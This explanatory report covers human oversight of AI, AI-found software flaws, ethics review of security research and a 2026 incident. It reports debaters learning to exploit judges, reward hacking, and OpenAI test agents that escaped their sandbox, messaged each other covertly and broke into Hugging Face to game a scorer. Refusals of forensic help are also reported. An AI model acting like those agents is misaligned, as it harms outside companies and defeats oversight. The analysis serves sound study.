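In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The averages don't show this difference, but it matters for committees because a reviewer who can't read code should expect to make the results worse by overruling a good code-checking model, yet may well improve on the model's opinion of a consent form.

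In the update, human-AI combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests giving the code to the AI and the consent form to the reviewer, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI explained its answers. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues, since an explanation that makes people defer to an AI more accurate than they are will raise their scores.

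### As the model pulls ahead

Reviewers benefit from an argument only if they can follow it. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge gained nothing from debates on any kind of question. Like Khan and colleagues, they found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was much smaller outside the story questions.

Oversight gets worse when only the overseen system improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who measured how often a weaker system successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games, including one that involved finding a backdoor (a deliberately hidden way into a program). For a given difference in strength, oversight succeeded most often in the debate game, but the success rate fell in all four games as that difference grew.

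There is less evidence about people. Carro and colleagues' judges gained more from the debate if they had been less confident beforehand, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Confirmation bias* attributes part of Bowman and colleagues' success to things the participants knew and the model didn't. That model scored 66% on the exam questions with the best method, and people now know far fewer things that models don't. A similar experiment today would therefore probably find a smaller gain over the model alone than the 2022 one did. It may find a larger gain over people alone, because the assistant would be much stronger.

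### From quiz questions to a test plan

All these experiments use questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues kept only story questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous. An oversight body deals with many questions that specialists dispute, and with some that have no answer key, such as how much risk depressed volunteers should bear.

Bowman and colleagues reply to part of this by arguing that researchers need the known answers only to test a method, and can then use it without them. A debate could run in the same way over a sandbox whose weaknesses nobody knows. But their reply can't provide an accuracy figure for that debate, since an 88% score on science fiction stories is weak evidence of how accurate a debate about networks would be.

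The judge in a debate also knows that one of the two answers is wrong, while the reader of a test plan doesn't know that there is anything to look for. Programmers who reviewed code found many more flaws after somebody told them to think about security. A judge in a debate already has that kind of prompt, but someone still has to decide to hold a debate about the sandbox's network connections rather than some other part of the plan.

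Flaws are also much rarer in practice than wrong answers are in these experiments. If 5% of test plans had a serious flaw, as in the earlier example of code changes, and judges were 88% accurate on sound and flawed plans alike, only 28% of their objections would be right. That rate might be acceptable if an objection just means asking a security engineer to review the plan, but an objection that unreliable would be a poor basis for cancelling a study.

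Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on evidence the judge can trust. Without certified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a different story. They expect useful debates in other fields to rely on something similar, such as experimental data in physics or a simulator in mathematics. Security suits this approach better than many fields do, because a debater could show the server's settings or demonstrate that the agent can reach an outside website. But a settings file is harder to understand than a sentence from a story, and Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate helps much less when the judge lacks the skill to interpret the evidence.

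The participants in these studies had little at stake. Michael and colleagues' debaters competed for places on a leaderboard, which is a weak incentive compared with the launch of a product. In real oversight, the company usually decides which documents the reviewers see, and it could leave out the server's settings. Defenders of these experiments can answer that an adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a harsher test than most companies would be. That is a fair answer about biased arguments, but it doesn't cover missing documents, because both debaters in the story experiments always had the whole text.

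Kenton and colleagues also remain optimistic because their debaters weren't trained to debate and their judges weren't trained to judge debates, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models through debates. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and others has since found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Another team trained debaters to convince a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An ethics committee has weaknesses too, and a debater trained on thousands of similar judges would probably have learned to exploit some that the committee is unaware of.

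## AI assistance in reviewers' daily work

AI models can now find security flaws that specialists missed for decades. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. A researcher had found them with an OpenAI model, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* (2026). The security firm Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), thought showing how to exploit the flaws was close to the limit of what people could do unaided. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's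 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching. It was also easier than the institute intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services directly, even though a security company had helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design.

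When a model reports a software flaw, a person usually has to decide whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Security teams call this triage, and their records show how AI output affects the people who do it.

### From false reports to too many real ones

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and copies of it run in phones, cars and televisions. When somebody reports a flaw, a small team decides whether it is a vulnerability and rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical, as lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

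In April 2019, the project began paying people who found vulnerabilities. During 2025, more and more people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and the team sometimes took a long time to disprove one. According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming some of them in public helped a little. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained that some reporters went to great lengths to argue that a minor finding was critical.

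Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl's bug-bounty payments would stop on 31 January. According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the reward gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

The false reports stopped within a few months. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that 15 or 16% of reports were turning out to be real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood. Almost every report now involved AI. Ending the payments may have driven away people gambling on a reward, but better models were probably at least as important. Developers from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying can't explain the change in their projects.

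The better reports put the team under more pressure than the false ones had. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four or five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. At 30 reports a month, the team would confirm about five vulnerabilities. Going by the average for much of 2026, around 13 more reports would be ordinary bugs, which also need fixing. In July, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could rest.

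Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The choice suggests that the security team badly needs more people who can judge a report.

### A bug or a vulnerability

In November, a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

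Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem in the code, but only five pointed to a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Stenberg also finds that AI models are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he adds that human reporters are too. The models often find strange combinations of settings that make curl misbehave but that hardly anyone would use.

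In the earlier calculation with 200 code changes, a reviewer who couldn't read code kept only the flags that came with a working demonstration. The reports to curl weaken the case for that filter, because they came with demonstrations too. A demonstration could show that curl does something unexpected, but judging whether it matters takes knowledge of how people use the program. A reviewer who accepted every successful demonstration would have kept dozens of harmless bugs along with the five vulnerabilities.

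The model's confidence is not a reliable guide either. In May, curl had received a report from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations. The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". After studying them for several hours, the curl team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Three of the other findings described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

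People can disagree for months about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In late 2025, somebody reported that curl mishandled web addresses that begin with a dot. The team fixed the problem in December but refused to call it a vulnerability, because an attack would have needed a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with the team in June.

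### How serious is it?

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's first figures on severity, which showed close agreement between the model and human experts. Hired security experts checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. They were within one level in 98%.

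Later checks were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for a much larger set of findings that the model had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes how the software security company Echo looked at 27 published flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability information, and Echo also has products to sell.

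| Source | Who checked | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Experts hired by Anthropic | 198 reports | 89% got the same rating |
| Anthropic | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 rated high or critical by the model | 91% were real, and 62% were high or critical |
| Help Net Security | Maintainers and independent scorers | 27 published flaws | 48% got the same rating; the model overrated 13 of the other 14 |
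| Garrity | Maintainers | Those with a rating from both sides | The model rated 91.5% high or critical, the maintainers 51.3% |

The people who know the software best agreed least with the model's ratings, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because the samples differ. For example, the model rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server as critical, but the program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. A security expert who doesn't work on the program could easily miss that, which may be why the hired experts agreed with the model so often. If they saw the model's rating before choosing their own, that would have raised agreement further.

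Maintainers aren't neutral either, since a low rating saves them work. They can also underestimate a flaw in good faith. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem behind the October emergency for two years but weren't concerned at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Others had noticed this kind of bug decades earlier but dismissed it as too hard to exploit, judging by what human attackers could do before AI models made exploitation easier.

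Suppose a scanner rates the flaw in the counselling study's login page as critical and the developer insists that it is minor. The ethics committee can't safely accept either rating, but it can ask what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw. A law professor can understand an answer such as "a password that only two administrators have" or "nothing". The committee would still need somebody to check that the answer is true.

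### The queue for human judgement

Finding flaws no longer takes much security training. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. Later steps still depend on skilled people.

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, nearly two thirds of them without the firms' review, and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step".

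The 94% makes the model look somewhat better than it is. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Commenting on an earlier version of these figures, Echo also pointed out that the firms probably didn't get a random sample. If they got the most promising findings first, the 31,590 they have not reviewed may contain a larger share of mistakes.

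Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were recent, it was probably missing some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The recency of the reports has become a less convincing explanation with time, although new reports kept arriving. The overload explanation fits what happened at curl. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

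Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt the company's accuracy figures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry.

A university could probably afford to scan every study's software, but its ethics committee would then receive long lists of findings with unreliable ratings. Companies already seem to have this problem. In Echo's survey of more than 80 security leaders in the United States, 37% said their biggest obstacle to improving the security of the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix, and only 11% planned to spend more on detection next. A committee with a small budget should probably pay for a few hours of a security engineer's time before it buys a scanner.

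### AI in ethics committees

Ethics committees also have a backlog of applications. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) describes proposals to have language models flag errors and omissions in applications so that committee members can spend more time on the harder ethical questions. Some researchers are exploring how to adapt models to particular ethical standards and cultures. Critics worry that members will rely on the models too much, that the models will repeat existing biases, and that commercial review boards will value speed over care.

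Flagging omissions seems like a good place to start, because members can check the results themselves. If a model flags that the counselling study's consent form leaves out who will keep the conversations, anybody can confirm this by reading the form, but most members have no way to check a model's assessment that the database is secure.

Using a model to sort applications is riskier. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, published in the journal *Ethics & Human Research*, presents an argument about this. A model can't directly observe whether a study treats people properly, so it relies on proxies, observable signs that stand in for ethical principles. In the counselling study, the phrase "password-protected database" might stand in for confidentiality. Human reviewers are supposed to notice when a sign is present without the protection it stands for.

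The paper argues that AI assistance can make things worse. Reviewers may come to depend on the model's sorting, and a model that learns from their reactions may learn to produce answers they like. For example, if reviewers keep approving applications that mention a password-protected database, the model could learn to treat that phrase as proof that a study is safe, and each approval would strengthen that association. The paper also lists hallucination (making things up) and reward hacking among the risks.

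The danger of over-reliance is the most convincing part, and it fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who found that committees recognised fewer unsafe plans when they had AI help. The argument that models learn to please reviewers depends more on how a committee uses the model. If the committee never feeds its decisions back, the model has much less to learn from, although it can still flatter a member within a single conversation. Models also make things up when nobody is reviewing them, so it seems unfair to blame reviewers for much of that.

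The paper's remedies include running practice drills for reviewers, making the model draw on source documents, and having models argue against each other. Each has drawbacks, and reviewers would need to know when to use which. That is a lot to ask of unpaid volunteers who already want more training in AI.

A committee could also check the sorting by fully reviewing a random sample of the applications that the model marked as routine. The sample would need to be fairly large. If ten applications have no problems, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows for problems in about a quarter of the rest. After 60 clean applications, the limit falls to about 5%. The check would still miss any problems that the members cannot recognise.

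### People who review AI-written code

At the leading AI companies, AI agents write a growing share of the code and people review it. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI studied this arrangement using what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their own practices. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, they concluded that even skilled reviewers lose some of their independence. An agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept that explanation.

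This fits the experiments by Jain and colleagues, where an AI fact-checker's mistakes misled people who saw its reasoning and verdict but not those who saw only its evidence. A company could similarly show reviewers the code first, and the agent's explanation only after they have written down their own view. Reviews would take longer, which is a drawback when there are so many of them.

Agents also write tests and documentation, and reviewers use the existing code as a guide to what is normal. After enough months, a reviewer may be comparing an agent's new work mainly with its old work. If the agent always misses a certain kind of flaw, its tests will probably miss it too.

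The researchers also warn that companies may leave their review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. If a rule requires one person to approve each change, and that person's load rises from ten changes a day to forty, the company still follows the rule but each change gets a quarter of the attention. Anthropic monitors its coding agents with a multi-layer system, and people read roughly thirty summaries from it a week. Whether that is enough depends on how many sessions there are and how well the automated layers choose what to pass on. The same question comes up when companies use AI to read transcripts after an incident.

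Much less is public about the reviewers' skill. For several safety duties, including the power to pause or restrict a model, the companies' published frameworks don't name a responsible person or team, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone with security training is involved. The study relies on public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen, so reviewers inside the companies may be more careful or more rushed than it suggests.

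curl uses AI in the opposite role. AI tools comment on proposed changes to its code, and people review the changes as well. Stenberg thinks the project would accept more bugs without these tools, but he doesn't let them replace the human reviewers.

### The flaws nobody found

These records contain only flaws that somebody reported. The Mythos report on curl in May found no memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program uses the computer's memory, although it covered the part of curl that handles the HTTP/2 protocol. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find such a flaw in that part. curl rated it high, the first flaw to get that rating since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Unless somebody introduced the mistake in between, the May scan and everyone who had reviewed that code missed it, and curl's records could not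 have shown this before September.

Field records also lack a comparison group, because nobody gave the same reports to similar reviewers with and without AI. A rise in confirmed vulnerabilities could therefore mean either that reviewers became better at judging reports or that they received better reports.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one tool finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second tool found half of the first tool's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws, the program has about 60. The two lists contain 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain to be found.

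This works only if the tools search independently. Models trained on similar code will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Stenberg already sees people submit detailed duplicates of each other's AI-assisted reports. The duplicates may mean that few flaws are left to find, or that the tools all search the same places.

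## Cases in which ethics review missed a security risk

In August 2020, Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, and the graduate student Qiushi Wu sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to show that such changes could get past the kernel's reviewers. No ethics committee saw the plan beforehand, and the one that heard about it afterwards decided that it had no authority over the study.

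### A fix that creates a flaw

If a program takes a block of memory and never releases it, that is a minor bug, and a patch (a proposed change to the code) can fix it with one line that releases the block. But if another part of the program keeps using the block after that, the patch creates a vulnerability, because an attacker may be able to fill that memory with something else. The new line looks correct by itself, so a reviewer has to know what the rest of the program does with the block. Wu and Lu called patches like this "hypocrite commits".

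Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, say they used a software tool to find three minor bugs in the Linux kernel and three places where it was one condition short of a vulnerability. They wrote three patches, each under five lines, that fixed a bug badly and supplied the missing condition. To keep the kernel safe, whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct one. By their account, maintainers agreed to this in all three cases, and no flawed patch entered any version of Linux.

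The program committee of the computer security conference that had accepted the paper later examined the patches and counted five, sent from two anonymous Gmail addresses (IEEE S&P, 2021). The researchers had sent one by accident, another was a valid fix, and three were flawed. The kernel developers accepted the valid fix but none of the flawed patches, for reasons that weren't necessarily related to the flaws. Three patches would have been a very small test of kernel review, and the committee found the paper's description misleading in places and the evidence for its main claims unconvincing.

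### What the university's committee decided

Wu and Lu hadn't applied for ethics approval because, they wrote, they did not think the study was human research. In November 2020, Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter and people objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other specialists signed a letter to the conference's chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They complained that the researchers had experimented on people with no sign of ethics approval. They also warned that automated systems, which copy changes from the main kernel into other versions, might copy a flawed patch without the later one that corrects it.

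The chairs told the researchers to clarify the matter with the university's ethics committee. By mid-December, the committee had decided that the study was outside its jurisdiction because it was not human-subjects research. The patches had gone out nearly four months earlier, so a refusal would have come too late to stop them.

Under US federal rules, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyses it, or about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information. The Department of Energy's *Human Subject(s)* specifies that interaction includes communication. Wu and Lu had emailed the maintainers and studied the replies, so the decision probably depended on whether the maintainers were people "about whom" they had obtained information. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying a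 process, had written to a community instead of individuals, and had collected no personal data.

That argument seems weak. If a maintainer answers "looks good" to a flawed patch, the researchers have learned that a particular person missed the flaw. The researchers later withheld the patches because publishing them would reveal who had replied. Still, the definition leaves room for disagreement, and the IEEE S&P committee remained divided over whether the maintainers were human subjects.

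The university's committee may also have been poorly informed when it made its decision. Members of the conference's committee read the paperwork and concluded that the researchers had given the university's committee too little detail about the experiment.

### The technical reviewers

Four reviewers read the paper for the conference. Two voted to accept it and two leaned that way, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. Because all four recommended acceptance, the full committee didn't discuss the paper at its online meeting. The reviewers knew a great deal about security, but nearly all of them overlooked whether the maintainers had agreed to take part, which an ethics reviewer would have asked first.

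After the university's decision, the reviewers and chairs discussed the paper again and kept it, which was probably their worst mistake. The ethics committee had found only that the study was outside its authority, and had not judged whether the experiment was safe or fair. The conference treated that finding as a reason to go ahead, so neither body had properly weighed the risk to the kernel or its maintainers.

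### The ban and the audit

On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki, another member of Lu's group, sent the kernel some poor patches. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes what followed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable versions, told Pakki to "stop submitting known-invalid patches". Pakki replied that the patches came from a new bug-finding tool. Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. He prepared to undo 190 earlier patches from the university, set aside 68 more that needed manual review, and advised maintainers to reject new patches from the university unless somebody could prove they were valid.

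Kroah-Hartman seems to have been wrong about the April patches. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) attributes them to a separate project and describes them as poor but sent in good faith. Cook (2021), a member of that advisory board, agreed that an announcement about the patches should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones. Kroah-Hartman's suspicion is understandable, because deliberate and accidental flaws can look identical in code. But a ban on university email addresses would not have stopped the original experiment, which used Gmail.

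The board then audited 435 changes linked to the university. According to *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* in Tom's Hardware, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and 25 had already been fixed by later changes. Of the remaining 22, one was removed at its author's request, and the others either no longer mattered or predated the research group. The changes that needed fixing, including those already fixed, made up about 15% of the total, but without the same figure for other contributors we can't tell whether the group was unusually careless.

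None of the deliberately flawed code reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. More than 80 developers helped with the review and fixes that followed the three emails containing the code, according to a message from Kroah-Hartman quoted in TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*.

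Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the conference's committee could vote on retracting it. They didn't want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its method. The committee had meanwhile concluded that the study violated the principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research. It thought the researchers could have learned at least as much, with far less risk, from a controlled experiment on a simulated project.

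In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they hadn't asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout for flawed patches. The code review experiments support this, since programmers found many more flaws after somebody mentioned security. But Wu and Lu's withdrawal letter contains a reasonable solution, which is to get approval from the community's leaders first. A few leaders could approve a test without warning every reviewer, much as a company's managers can authorise a fake phishing email without telling the staff.

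### Missing knowledge or missing authority

The university's committee may have lacked the security knowledge to see the danger, or its rules may have put the question outside its remit. Its decision fits the second explanation better, because a committee that finds no human subjects in a study has no reason to assess the risks. A security engineer on the committee who read the definition of human subjects the same way would have reached the same decision.

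Michael Oakes, the University of Minnesota's incoming interim vice-president for research, had led ethics committees for 20 years. He told Times Higher Education that applying their procedures to computer science experiments was misguided and that oversight belonged in the department (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021). The department had not overseen this experiment either. Its leaders, Heimdahl and Terveen, wrote in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) that they had learned the details only that day, 21 April, eight months after the experiment.

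What a committee knows probably still affects how it reads its rules. A form about "patches" sounds like a study of software. Somebody who knows that kernel review is largely people answering emails is more likely to see the maintainers as research subjects, and to ask what happens if one of them applies a patch before reading the correction. IEEE S&P warns that ethics committees may be completely unfamiliar with many ethical questions in security research, such as how to disclose a vulnerability, and committee members report in surveys that they lack technical understanding.

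### Encore

An earlier study gives clearer evidence for the problem of remit. Sam Burnett of Georgia Tech and Nick Feamster, who later moved to Princeton, built Encore, a system that used strangers' browsers to measure internet censorship. Website owners added one line of code to their pages. When someone in a country such as Iran opened one of these pages, their browser silently requested an image from a site that might be blocked and reported whether it had loaded. Burnett and Feamster (2015) collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries and confirmed, for example, that China and Iran were blocking Twitter and Facebook.

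Encore could make a visitor's browser request a banned site, which a censor might mistake for the visitor trying to read it. Georgia Tech's ethics committee had nevertheless said informally by February 2014 that Encore was not human-subjects research, and it formally declined to review the project that September. Princeton's committee reached the same view in February 2015. Both committees reasoned that the researchers did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information.

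The main danger of Encore was that it could cause a censor to collect data about a person. This mattered more than whether an internet address identifies a person, which people dispute. Narayanan and Zevenbergen, in *No Encore for Encore?*, point out that the definition of identifiable information comes from medical and behavioural research. Its drafters probably didn't anticipate a study that causes somebody else to collect the data. A committee could understand Encore perfectly and still find no rule that covered this risk. For instance, somebody at Princeton's research integrity office knew roughly how the technique worked, because the office raised the point that users have little control over the traffic their browsers generate.

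The researchers themselves did most to reduce the risk. In March 2014, they began collecting measurements with a list of more than 300 web addresses and started discussing the ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. By May, ethical concerns had led them to limit Encore to a few sites. The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers already contacted routinely because so many pages included their buttons and videos.

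SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networking, accepted the paper after a heated debate but printed a statement above it that endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. Its reviewers worried that users might be punished in countries without due process, and believed that most people living under censorship would refuse to take part. Burnett and Feamster replied that explaining the technique in many languages was impractical, and that consent could increase the danger because users could no longer plausibly deny that they meant to visit the site. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubt that deniability helps much in a country without fair trials. They also found little information on whether anyone is punished for merely trying to open a blocked site, so the size of the risk is unclear.

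SIGCOMM's committee would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their ethics committees. It noted that the ethics committees "did not flag the research as unethical", which was true, but they had declined to review it. SIGCOMM gave some weight to an ethical judgement that nobody had made, as IEEE S&P did five years later.

### How far two cases go

Both studies are well known because they caused controversy, so they show how a review can fail but not how often this happens. When a committee persuades a team to drop a dangerous experiment, there is no controversy and perhaps no paper. Worse failures may also have gone unnoticed, since complaints about the Linux study began only after Lu posted the abstract.

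To estimate a failure rate, researchers could ask security specialists to look for serious risks in a random sample of computing projects that ethics committees had declined to review. They would also need to examine projects that committees did review, to see how many risks the committees caught. Until somebody does this, the two cases are a reason to check how a committee handles studies without "human subjects", but not enough to show that ethics committees usually miss security risks.

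### Remedies

IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee for its 2022 conference, with members who have a background in human-subjects research and related fields. The committee would review every paper that an author or reviewer flagged, and it could reject a paper regardless of technical merit. Approval from a university committee would not exempt anyone. These changes added ethics expertise to a conference that already had plenty of security expertise.

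The checkbox fixes the most obvious failure of 2020, when one reviewer's remark led to no action. A single tick would now be enough to send a paper to the ethics committee, but a reviewer still has to notice the problem. If each of four reviewers independently had a one in four chance of noticing it, at least one would flag the paper about 68% of the time. Counting the flagged papers would not show how well this works, because the count leaves out problems that every reviewer missed.

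Narayanan and Zevenbergen had already identified a more basic weakness in conference review. It happens after the research is finished, so it can block publication but can't recall an email or a browser's request. The prospect of rejection may deter some harmful studies, though Narayanan and Zevenbergen worry that it will scare researchers away from acceptable ones too. They also noted that conference committees rarely include ethicists and disband after each conference. A standing committee should help with both problems.

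Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers seeking money from certain funding programmes at the university to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. They must complete the review before they receive the money, while the project's design can still change. The review covers risks to people who are not research subjects, such as Linux users. However, it misses projects funded in other ways, and its panel can only judge the risks that it recognises or that applicants describe.

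The Linux advisory board recommended that the University of Minnesota find an experienced developer to check its work internally, improve its patches, and stop controversial projects at the idea stage. The board offered to help find one, and planned a guide to best practices for researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Such a developer would know about the systems that copy patches between kernel versions, and would probably know whom to ask for permission.

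AI researchers still run some studies that no ethics committee has seen. Shi and colleagues' 2026 experiment on AI oversight, for example, showed crowdworkers potentially harmful material without ethics review. A conference with an ethics box could at least have questioned the experiment before publication.

The Linux study would also be easy to repeat with AI. A team could have an AI agent send patches to hundreds of open-source projects and count how many the maintainers accept. A committee following Minnesota's reading might again find no human subjects, and conference reviewers would see the study only after the agent had sent the patches. The team should ask the projects' leaders first, and an ethics committee could tell the team to do so even if it declines to review the study.

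## The 2026 investigations of AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to try to get a passing score. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of the company's production systems and took credentials, code and test-related data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Hugging Face announced the break-in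 on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side, and OpenAI examined its own systems with the help of outside advisers. Three AI researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote a third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

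### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's engineers had to work out what had happened while they were still repairing the damage. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, finishing in hours work that would usually take days. They also worked with outside forensic specialists.

The first AI models the engineers tried refused to help. Investigating an attack requires showing the model real attack commands, and the safeguards on commercial models did not distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the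 company. A company without people who can set up a large model during an emergency would have had to read the log by hand or persuade an AI company to lift its safeguards.

Hugging Face published the full timeline on 27 July. Its summary, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Some of the evidence came from the logs of an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, which the engineers recovered while stopping the attack. Reading the evidence took specialist skill. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account by the IT firm noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the engineers eventually recovered, because the agents had disguised the rest.

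Even so, the engineers seem to have misread what the agents were after. They described one agent trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later counted about 700 agents and concluded that they had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

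Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team could also read the agents' reasoning. A search of a company's files for test data looks much the same from outside whether the searcher wants the answers or the marking scheme. More forensic skill would probably not have helped Hugging Face here, because it lacked access to the agents' reasoning.

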